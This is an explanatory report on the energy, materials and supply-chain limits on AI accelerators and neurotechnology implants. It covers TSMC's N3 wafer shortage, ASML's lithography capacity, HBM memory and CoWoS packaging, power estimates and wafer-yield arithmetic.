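# Energy, Materials and Supply-Chain Limits on AI Compute and Neurotechnology

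## What limits the growth of AI hardware and neurotechnology

AI accelerators are chip packages built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples, and they provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute. Neurotechnology covers wearable and implanted devices that record from the nervous system or stimulate it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device of this kind that turns brain signals into commands for a machine or sends signals back to the brain.

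AI hardware and neurotechnology are at very different stages. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have only begun to leave clinical trials. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) identifies Neuracle's NEO, which China's regulator approved in 2026, as reportedly the first invasive BCI with commercial approval. Both industries need more than money to grow quickly, because their products depend on things that take years to build or that very few suppliers make.

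### From chip design to a running data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own AI accelerators. All except Huawei send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC, which does most of its work in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Most current accelerators use process nodes (generations of chip manufacturing) in TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre range. Making the chips also consumes minerals, gases and other specialist materials.

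A logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC joins the memory and logic dies in a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's main version of this process is called CoWoS.

Server makers then mount the accelerators in racks with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, and its processors use over 100 kW, about ten times the load of a rack in a conventional data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat away. The coolant passes the heat to water, and chillers expel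 it outdoors. The site also needs diesel generators for outages and a grid connection or its own power plant, often both.

### From electrode to patient

Brain implants use electrodes, small contacts that pick up electrical activity from neurons or deliver current to them. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads that penetrate the motor cortex. Precision Neuroscience lays its array on the surface of the brain. Synchron's device has 16 electrodes on a stent inside a blood vessel, so surgeons can implant it without opening the skull. However, Sen and colleagues put its data rate at 100 to 1,000 times lower than what penetrating devices need.

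Amplifiers strengthen the signal from the electrodes, converters digitize it, and a radio transmits the data to a receiver outside the head. Some implants also have a processor that compresses the signal before transmission. Implants receive power through the skin, usually from an external coil to an implanted one, and many store it in a battery. Engineers measure a device's capacity in channels, which are independent lines for recording or stimulation. A device can have far fewer channels than electrodes.

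Most medical BCIs assemble these functions from separate components in a canister that replaces a piece of skull or sits in the chest with wires to the brain. Columbia Engineering's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (2025) describes BISC, which puts everything on one chip 50 micrometres thick. BISC has 65,536 electrodes and records from 1,024 channels at a time. TSMC manufactured it on a 0.13-micrometre process, many generations older than anything in a current accelerator, so implants like it can be made without competing with Nvidia for TSMC's most advanced production lines.

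Before a working chip can be used in a patient, its maker needs materials that the body tolerates for ten years or more, a factory that can assemble and test the device, and a regulator's permission. A surgical team then has to implant it.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

Memory cannot do the work of a logic die, and a spare electrode array cannot do the work of a surgeon. When inputs cannot replace one another, output follows a minimum rule:

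output = the smallest value, across all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per unit)

The input with the smallest value is the binding constraint, so only more of that input raises output. Suppose each accelerator needs two logic dies, eight memory stacks and one packaging slot, and a month's supply is as follows.

| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
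| Logic dies | 300,000 | 2 | 150,000 |
| Memory stacks | 800,000 | 8 | 100,000 |
| Packaging slots | 120,000 | 1 | 120,000 |

The industry can make 100,000 accelerators. If TSMC doubles its output of logic dies to 600,000, there is enough logic for 300,000 accelerators, but the industry still makes 100,000 because memory is the scarcest input. If the memory makers double their output instead, production rises by only a fifth, to 120,000, because packaging then limits production.

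The industry looked somewhat like this in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. An accelerator designer who wanted more logic dies could try to outbid phone makers for some of the other 88%. Other buyers used so little packaging and HBM that growth in the supply for accelerators depended on new production.

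The 90% figure for packaging is better evidence of a shortage than the 90% figure for HBM. For packaging, Epoch AI compared use with capacity, so little of the capacity stood idle. For HBM, it compared purchases with the value of the market, which AI companies would dominate even in a glut. Better evidence of a memory shortage is a Micron executive's statement in December 2025 that the gap between demand and supply was the largest in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI also had to infer chip volumes from revenue and analysts' reports, but errors in those estimates are unlikely to explain a gap between 12% and 90%.

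The minimum rule simplifies by assuming that inputs are used in fixed proportions. A designer can respond to expensive memory by putting less of it on each chip, and a data-centre owner who cannot get grid power can burn gas on site. The rule applies to quantities and can mislead when analysts apply it to growth rates. A calculator on a Stanford course site takes the growth of compute supply to be the lowest of the growth rates of chips, memory, energy and networks, citing Liebig's law of the minimum, the principle that the scarcest nutrient limits crop growth. This shortcut works only if all the inputs are equally scarce at the start. In the table above, output could rise by half with no new logic dies if memory and packaging caught up.

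Which constraint binds also depends on the time horizon, because inputs differ in lead time, the time from ordering or starting something to having it in use. In Epoch AI's model, logic dies are in fabrication about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after being told the job would take two years. Nearly every input is therefore fixed over a few months, but companies can add most of them over several years, though only if they start early enough. Accelerators that arrive before there is power to run them will sit in storage.

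### Heat, factories and export bans

One physical limit is heat. *MINDFUL*, by Eichler, Gilhotra and colleagues, notes that brain tissue can warm by only 1–2 °C before cells are at risk. This limits an implant to tens of milliwatts. More money does not raise the tissue's tolerance, but engineers can design around the limit by spreading the heat over a larger area or using less energy per bit of data. Heat is also a problem in data centres, but their owners can buy more cooling equipment.

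More spending eventually removes industrial limits, such as a shortage of factories or skilled staff. This takes a long time partly because suppliers have to expand together. A memory company that doubles its HBM output gains little if TSMC lacks the packaging capacity to match, so each company has reason to wait for evidence that the others are expanding.

Political limits can appear or vanish when governments change the rules. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Buyers try to act before such changes. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory went to purchasers outside the companies that Epoch AI tracks, which fits reports that Chinese firms were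 stockpiling memory before new controls. Political limits can also interact with industrial ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sale will not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers, which is harder when factories have little spare capacity.

Any of these limits can cause a shortage, which may raise prices or leave buyers waiting for deliveries. Memory prices rose in 2025. The companies that make HBM also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, so AI demand pushed up prices for those buyers too. But a supplier with a few very large customers may prefer to keep its prices near the agreed level and ration deliveries, since a customer who feels exploited can leave when the shortage ends. Something like this seems to be happening with accelerators, because leaders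 at most major AI companies say publicly that they want more chips than they can get, which would not happen if anyone willing to pay the going rate could buy them.

An export ban forbids open-market sales at any price, but demand remains. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, although the high end of its range for the smuggled amount is more than five times the low end. A flat official price is therefore weak evidence that an input is plentiful.

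### Converting chips to power

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is not very informative, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A Google TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

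The unit is based on specification sheets and ignores memory speed and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

The same unit gives a quick estimate of electricity needs. By the end of 2025 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An H100 has a rated power of 700 W. Servers, networks, cooling and other equipment need power too, and Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 to allow for them:

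15 million × 700 W = 10.5 GW for the chips

10.5 GW × 2.5 = about 26 GW for the whole facilities

Epoch AI's own estimate is about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI added up the rated power of each chip model and estimated the late-2025 sales that companies had not yet reported.

The first step of the calculation is approximate because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's figures for four chips show how much this ratio varies.

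| Chip | Rated power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.315 | about 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 W | 2.53 | about 550 |
| Google TPU v7 | 960 W | 2.33 | about 410 |

In the stock of chips at the end of 2025, less efficient older models roughly offset more efficient newer ones, so 700 W was a fair average. That figure will overstate the power needs of later stocks. Efficiency gains have not reduced total consumption, because leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, while the compute that companies buy each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

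The multiplier is uncertain too. Epoch AI took 2.5 from a data centre with one type of Nvidia server, but states in the documentation for its sales database that facilities draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW in March 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip. If those chips had the H100's rating, the multiplier was about 2.1, which would lower the estimate to about 22 GW. The method therefore supports no more precision than "tens of gigawatts". All these totals also assume that every chip runs at full power. Actual consumption is lower because workloads vary and some delivered chips were not yet running.

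Implants draw far less power than AI hardware. Sen and colleagues put the power ceiling for a whole implant near 70 mW and a sensible design budget near 35 mW. Multiplying the area and power density figures from Eichler and colleagues gives about 8 mW for Neuralink's chip and 39 mW for BISC. If each drew a round 25 mW, a million implants would draw 25 kW, about a quarter of the load of one NVL72 rack.

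Charging losses increase the total power that implants need, but the total stays small. Sen and colleagues report that coils deliver between 5% and 60% of the energy to implants no more than 5 mm deep. Even at 5%, chargers for a million implants would have to supply about 500 kW, as much as five server racks use. Neurotechnology could therefore grow enormously before it required a new power station. Its main power limit is the heat each device releases inside a person's head.

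## Making logic chips

In 2025, AI chips used only about an eighth of the supply of advanced logic dies, so these dies were not the scarce part of an accelerator. That changed in 2026 because nearly every AI chip designer moved to TSMC's N3 process node at about the same time. TSMC cannot quickly make more N3 wafers because a new factory takes years to build and equip.

### From wafer to tested die

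A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines build transistors and wiring on it one layer at a time. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist. A developer then washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the uncovered film. An advanced wafer goes through dozens of these cycles over several months.

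The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and fabs need them for the finest layers of current accelerators. To make EUV light, the machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin per second, turning each droplet into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors.

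The last mirrors project the pattern onto a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, and the machine moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface. A single die therefore cannot normally exceed 858 mm². Nvidia's recent accelerators get around this limit by joining two large dies.

When the wafer is finished, fine probes touch the contacts on each die and test equipment checks whether the circuits work. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go on to packaging. The dies have to be tested before packaging because a bad one would waste the expensive memory packaged with it.

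### How many accelerators a wafer yields

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 dies of 800 mm² if none of it went to waste. But rectangular dies cannot fill a circle. A standard approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, where d is the wafer's diameter and A the die's area:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 88.4 − 23.6 = about 65

Some of the 65 will have defects, such as a speck of dust that breaks a wire. If defects land at random with an average density D, the Poisson distribution gives the share of dies that have none:

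yield = exp(−AD)

With 0.1 defects per cm² and a die of 8 cm², the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%. The wafer then has about 29 defect-free dies, enough for 14 accelerators with two dies each.

A large die is much more likely to contain a defect than a small one. The table compares an 800 mm² accelerator die with a 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies at 100 mm² | Perfect dies at 800 mm² |
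|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

Chip companies can sell some imperfect dies. Most of an AI processor consists of many copies of the same block, so the manufacturer can switch off the faulty copies and sell the die with the others working. The die in Nvidia's H100 has 144 such blocks, and Nvidia sells every chip in the main version with 132 switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks still meets the specification.

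Suppose that repeated blocks cover 80% of the 800 mm² die and that the design can spare one of them. The die is then usable if it has no defect in the other 20% of its area (probability exp(−0.16) = 0.85) and at most one defect in the blocks (probability exp(−0.64) × 1.64 = 0.86). The yield is therefore 74%, which gives 48 usable dies per wafer, enough for 24 accelerators. A design that can tolerate two defects in its blocks gives 27 accelerators per wafer. Spare blocks can therefore nearly double a wafer's output without a new factory.

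The defect density here is a round number for a mature process, and TSMC's actual figure for N3 may differ. The Poisson formula also somewhat underestimates yield, because real defects tend to cluster, so more of them land on dies that are already bad.

### Why capacity grows slowly

A speck of dust can ruin a die, so fabs make chips in cleanrooms, large halls with heavily filtered air and floors that damp vibration. Builders have to finish the cleanroom before anyone can install machines. In April 2026, TSMC said a fab takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). Fitting out the building takes many more months. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by October 2026 and was installing the machines, but it does not expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027.

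A new process node takes even longer. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. A14 is the successor to TSMC's 2-nanometre node, N2, and TSMC plans to start volume production in 2028.

TSMC is spending far more than before. In July 2026 it raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% for advanced processes, and it confirmed the new budget in October. Because of construction times, money spent on a new site in 2026 will produce few wafers before 2028. Supply in 2026 depends on what TSMC spent several years earlier, when it was more cautious. The boom in AI data centres began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025 (Chiam,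 Xie and Wang, 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, from the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis).

A finished cleanroom also needs lithography machines. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which makes it a chokepoint, a supplier whose loss would stop production. It depends on specialist suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to between 105 and 110. It had similar plans for the immersion machines that print the less demanding layers, starting from about 130 a year. ASML also makes a newer, high-NA EUV machine that prints finer patterns, but TSMC does not plan to adopt it until 2030.

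If a wafer needs roughly 20 EUV exposures and a machine makes roughly 2,500 a day, each machine can support about 3,750 wafers a month, and 65 machines can support about 240,000. That is more than TSMC's entire N3 capacity in mid-2026. However, ASML has to divide its machines among TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers, and these companies need the machines for several nodes at once.

Cleanroom space seems to have been a tighter limit than machines in 2026. Chiam and colleagues name it as the reason TSMC could not simply start more N3 wafers. Machines are likely to matter more as new buildings open. In July TSMC's finance chief saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, but by October TSMC described the supply of equipment as tight. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML also warned in October that its planned capacity for those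 years would not fully meet demand, and it was looking for ways to expand further.

### The shortage of N3 wafers

TSMC began selling N3 chips in 2023, mostly for phones and PCs. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek used the node for phone processors, and Intel used it for laptop chips. AI accelerators were largely on older nodes, but their designers have since turned to N3. Nvidia is moving to it with Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell GPUs, and Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X also use it. A rack of Rubin GPUs also contains processors, network switches and optical-link chips made on N3.

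Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI, including host processors and networking chips, would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output that year, with phones and PCs taking most of the rest. They expected AI demand to reach 86% of output in 2027, even with the capacity TSMC will have added by then. Part of that increase comes from phone makers' existing plans to move to N2. These are a consultancy's estimates, based on its own forecasts of chip shipments, and TSMC does not publish figures that would confirm them.

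Other reports broadly agree. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, still short of demand. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that N3, N2 and advanced packaging remained in short supply in the third quarter. Chen's supply-chain sources described Nvidia and Apple as the dominant customers and said Amazon had recently gained N3 capacity.

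TSMC can get more N3 wafers out of its existing fabs in several ways. It can run its lines beyond their rated capacity, and Chiam and colleagues expected utilisation above 100% in the second half of 2026. It can also move some processing steps to other fabs with spare capacity, or convert 5-nanometre equipment to N3. Conversion leaves less 5-nanometre capacity for AI chips, because Blackwell GPUs use a version of that process and Nvidia was still expected to ship more of them than Rubins in 2026.

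### What phone makers could give up

Until new fabs open, one customer can get many more wafers only if another gives some up. Phone makers are the most likely to give them up. They had ordered chips expecting phone sales to grow slightly in 2026, but expensive memory was raising phone prices, and Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would instead fall by more than 10%.

They put the phone makers' share of N3 at 437,000 wafers in 2026 and estimated what AI companies could do with part of it.

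| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger shift, of 109,000 wafers, would yield 1.5 million TPU v7s. At 2.33 H100-equivalents each, they would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Based on TechNode's capacity figures, the wafers are only 5–6% of a year's N3 output and would increase AI's supply of N3 wafers by roughly 9%. The new accelerators would also need memory and packaging, which were scarce as well.

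The Rubin estimate is puzzling because it implies only about 6 GPUs per wafer. Each Rubin has two large compute dies, and the calculation for 800 mm² dies gave 14 accelerators per wafer even with every imperfect die discarded. At that rate, 109,000 wafers would make about 1.5 million Rubins. The TPU estimate, by contrast, implies about 14 chips per wafer.

Chiam and colleagues do not explain the low figure for Rubin. They may have set aside wafers for the other N3 chips in a Rubin rack, but those chips would have to use more than half of the silicon to explain the whole gap. Poor early yields are another possible explanation. A defect density of about 0.2 per cm², twice the figure in the example, would yield six GPUs per wafer if Nvidia could not salvage any imperfect dies. Some combination of the two seems more likely than either alone. Until the reason is known, 0.7 million should be treated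 as a cautious estimate that could be considerably too low.

It is also unclear how many wafers phone makers have released. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter of 2026 but rose by 10% in the third. These figures do not show a collapse in phone orders, but they are weak evidence about N3 because they cover all process nodes and Apple's preparations for new iPhones usually lift the third quarter.

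### TSMC's outlook in late 2026

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. It has made an exception for N3, and in October 2026 it added another fab to its plans. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives the schedule from the company's earnings call.

| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
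| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027. That should ease the N3 shortage, since moving phone processors to N2 frees N3 capacity, although demand for N2 from AI chips will also grow. In total, the company had nearly 20 fabs under construction, including packaging plants.

Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to a report on the same call (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, but capacity for advanced nodes can grow faster because they will get most of the new capacity. The gap between supply and demand was still large, and customers kept raising their forecasts, so Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

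The company making these statements has an interest in reassuring its investors. Asian chip shares were falling sharply on the day of the October call, partly over doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for data centres. Customers also have reason to exaggerate their needs when supply is short. Wei acknowledged this in July, joking that every customer tells the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth".

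TSMC discounts what customers ask for, and it has sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage. After these checks, it still estimated that demand exceeded supply. It is spending more than $60 billion a year on the basis of that estimate, and would find the money hard to recover if demand disappeared. These are good reasons to believe that the shortage is real, but no public figure shows how many more wafers customers would buy.

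### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

Samsung and Intel are the only companies besides TSMC that could make leading accelerators in volume for American designers. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, although Tesla is also having them made at TSMC, and it has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues. The US government backs Intel, so American companies may gain political goodwill by ordering from it. Chiam and colleagues still judge that TSMC has a clear technological lead over both.

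Changing manufacturer is slow because each company's process has its own design rules. Engineers have to rework much of a chip before another fab can make it, then produce test chips and fix what goes wrong. Wei said in July that a customer needs about five years to learn a process, test it, prepare capacity and reach high volume. Wei is not a neutral judge of competitors, and five years is probably an overestimate for a customer who chooses a process already in production. Even so, a designer who began switching in late 2026 would be unlikely to get large volumes before 2028, when several of TSMC's new fabs should be open.

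Yield matters too, especially for AI chips, because their dies are large. If a rival's process had 0.3 defects per cm² and TSMC's had 0.1, the share of perfect phone-sized dies would drop from 90% to 74%, which a discount on wafers could offset. The share of perfect 800 mm² dies would drop from 45% to 9%. Spare blocks would narrow the gap, but large accelerator dies would still be among the hardest products to move from TSMC to a rival. Samsung and Intel could probably help sooner by making smaller chips, such as phone processors or some of the supporting chips in a server, which would free TSMC's lines for accelerators.

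Samsung and Intel cannot relieve the shortage of lithography machines, since they also buy from ASML. An analyst on TSMC's July call asked whether competitors might take more of ASML's new production slots and build large capacity. That would give chip designers more choice of manufacturer but leave fewer machines for TSMC.

Terafab, a chip-manufacturing project started by Tesla and SpaceX, would bring new money and a new building, but it would need EUV machines from the same supplier as other chipmakers and would face the same construction times as other chip factories. In October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, on the condition that TSMC would run the factory.

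## Memory and advanced packaging

Extra N3 wafers are useful only if chip designers can also get memory for the new dies and space on a packaging line to join the two. Packaging capacity has grown quickly since 2023. Memory became much scarcer in 2026, and the factories that could end the shortage will produce little before late 2027.

### Why accelerators need fast memory

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, an accelerator reads the weights from memory and uses them in a long series of multiplications and additions. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. Nvidia's H100 can read about 3,350 GB per second from its memory, so one pass through the weights takes

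70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 0.021 seconds

A single user can therefore get at most about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token would take the H100 less than 0.0001 seconds, so its processor would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Data-centre operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. But the accelerator also has to store intermediate results for every conversation and read them separately, so serving more users at once takes both more memory and faster memory.

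The speed of memory depends on how many data lines it has and how fast each line runs. A standard module of server memory has 64 data lines and delivers about 50 GB per second. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048. Nvidia wants each line to carry about 11 gigabits per second, according to Chiam and colleagues, which would give one stack

2,048 × 11 ÷ 8 = about 2,800 GB per second

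### How HBM and CoWoS work

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers. Memory makers grind DRAM dies down to a few tens of micrometres, run copper connections vertically through them and stack them on a base die that communicates with the processor. Twelve dies of 3 GB each make a 36 GB stack. Nvidia's B300 has eight of these stacks, or 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100.

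Eight HBM4 stacks have more than 16,000 data lines, far too many for an ordinary circuit board. CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, provides finer wiring on a thin layer called an interposer. TSMC makes interposers on a wafer and attaches the logic dies and HBM stacks to them side by side. It then cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each package on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. In the older version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for Blackwell, has small silicon bridges only where the dies need dense wiring, so packages can be larger.

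About 14 of these packages fit on a wafer, according to the formula for dies per wafer. Each package has two 800 mm² logic dies and eight HBM stacks, which cover about 2,570 mm² if each stack takes the 11 by 11 mm that Epoch AI allows. In the earlier example with one spare block, a logic wafer supplied enough dies for 24 accelerators, so large accelerators can need more packaging wafers than logic wafers.

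### Where yield is lost

Each layer in an HBM stack is another chance for a bad connection. If each of 12 layers succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the stack, the share of good stacks is

0.99^12 = 0.886, or 89%

If each layer has a 99% chance of success, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks are good. Lowering the success rate to 98% per layer leaves only 78% of 12-layer stacks good. Some stacks also work but run too slowly. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that memory makers were struggling to reach Nvidia's target speed at acceptable yields, and that Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung.

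Memory makers test each stack before they sell it. Without those tests, all eight stacks in an accelerator would work only 38% of the time (0.886^8), and most packages would fail with expensive logic dies inside them.

Packaging causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages succeed, and somewhat fewer CoWoS-L packages. When a package fails, the memory in it is lost too. An accelerator with eight 12-layer stacks contains 96 DRAM dies. At a packaging yield of 95%, the number of dies that memory makers have to stack for each working accelerator is

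96 ÷ (0.886 × 0.95) = about 114

Nearly one die in six is therefore wasted, on top of the dies that failed before stacking.

### How HBM displaces ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4 will take nearly four times as much. HBM needs more area because its dies must fit vertical connections and some dies are lost in stacking.

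Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a month and a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds 2,400 GB. An HBM wafer then holds 800 GB, or 600 GB with HBM4. The table shows what happens if the factory doubles its HBM output.

| | HBM wafers | HBM output | Ordinary wafers | Ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20,000 | 16 million GB | 80,000 | 192 million GB |
| Twice the HBM, at three times the area | 40,000 | 32 million GB | 60,000 | 144 million GB |
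| Twice the HBM, all HBM4 | 53,300 | 32 million GB | 46,700 | 112 million GB |

In the second row, the factory gives up 48 million GB of ordinary memory, a quarter of its output, to make 16 million GB more HBM. In the third row, ordinary output falls by 42% because the factory's existing HBM production also switches to the type that uses more area.

Chiam and colleagues' demand figures for 2026 imply that HBM is about 9% of all DRAM bits. If HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, it would use 22–28% of DRAM wafers.

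Memory makers could shift wafers to HBM if people bought fewer phones and PCs. A 25% fall in consumer shipments would free enough wafers to meet about 20% of the year's HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues compare the 27.7 billion gigabits freed to nearly 80% of that demand, but this counts ordinary memory, and the same wafers would yield only about a quarter as many bits of HBM4. In their base case, consumer shipments fall by only 10–15%, which would free enough wafers to meet 8–12% of HBM demand. They think memory makers had already planned for a fall of this size.

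AI servers need a lot of ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. A Rubin rack has 36 central processors with 1,536 GB of DRAM each, three times as much per processor as in the previous generation. That totals 55 terabytes, compared with about 21 terabytes of HBM across the rack's 72 GPUs. AI companies' orders for more HBM therefore partly compete with their own orders for ordinary DRAM.

HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a reason to expand HBM production. By March 2026 ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that its margins were close to those on existing HBM contracts, or even higher. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would probably have to pay more for extra HBM in 2027. The market-research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth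 Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 288 GB in a Rubin GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. Epoch AI estimates that all the components in an H200, which has 141 GB of older HBM, cost $3,480.

### Epoch AI's estimates of component use

HBM's share of component costs was already rising before 2026. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each part of an accelerator from company accounts, supplier filings and analysts' reports, then multiplied it by the number of chips made each quarter.

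| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. More memory per chip was an important cause. Allowing for error in the HBM estimate alone, HBM's share of spending was 48–56% in early 2024 and 60–67% in late 2025, so the rise looks real. The ranges overlap only if the errors in all the components combine in the worst possible way.

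Because a component can be expensive without being scarce, Epoch AI also compared use with supply. It allowed for manufacturing delays, unsold stock and failed parts. It inferred the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, took packaging capacity from industry reports, and used Micron's estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the supply of both packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of logic. A second version of the model, with different timing assumptions, gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

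The quarterly estimates show the pressure moving from packaging to memory. The four companies used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83–86% in later quarters as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The 97% is uncertain because Epoch AI assigned much of Nvidia's year-end stock of parts and unfinished chips to that quarter. But SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, so the share probably did rise.

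### How packaging eased in 2026

TSMC has roughly doubled its packaging capacity each year since 2023. The figures up to 2025 are those Epoch AI used, and the 2026 figure is a TrendForce projection cited in TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |

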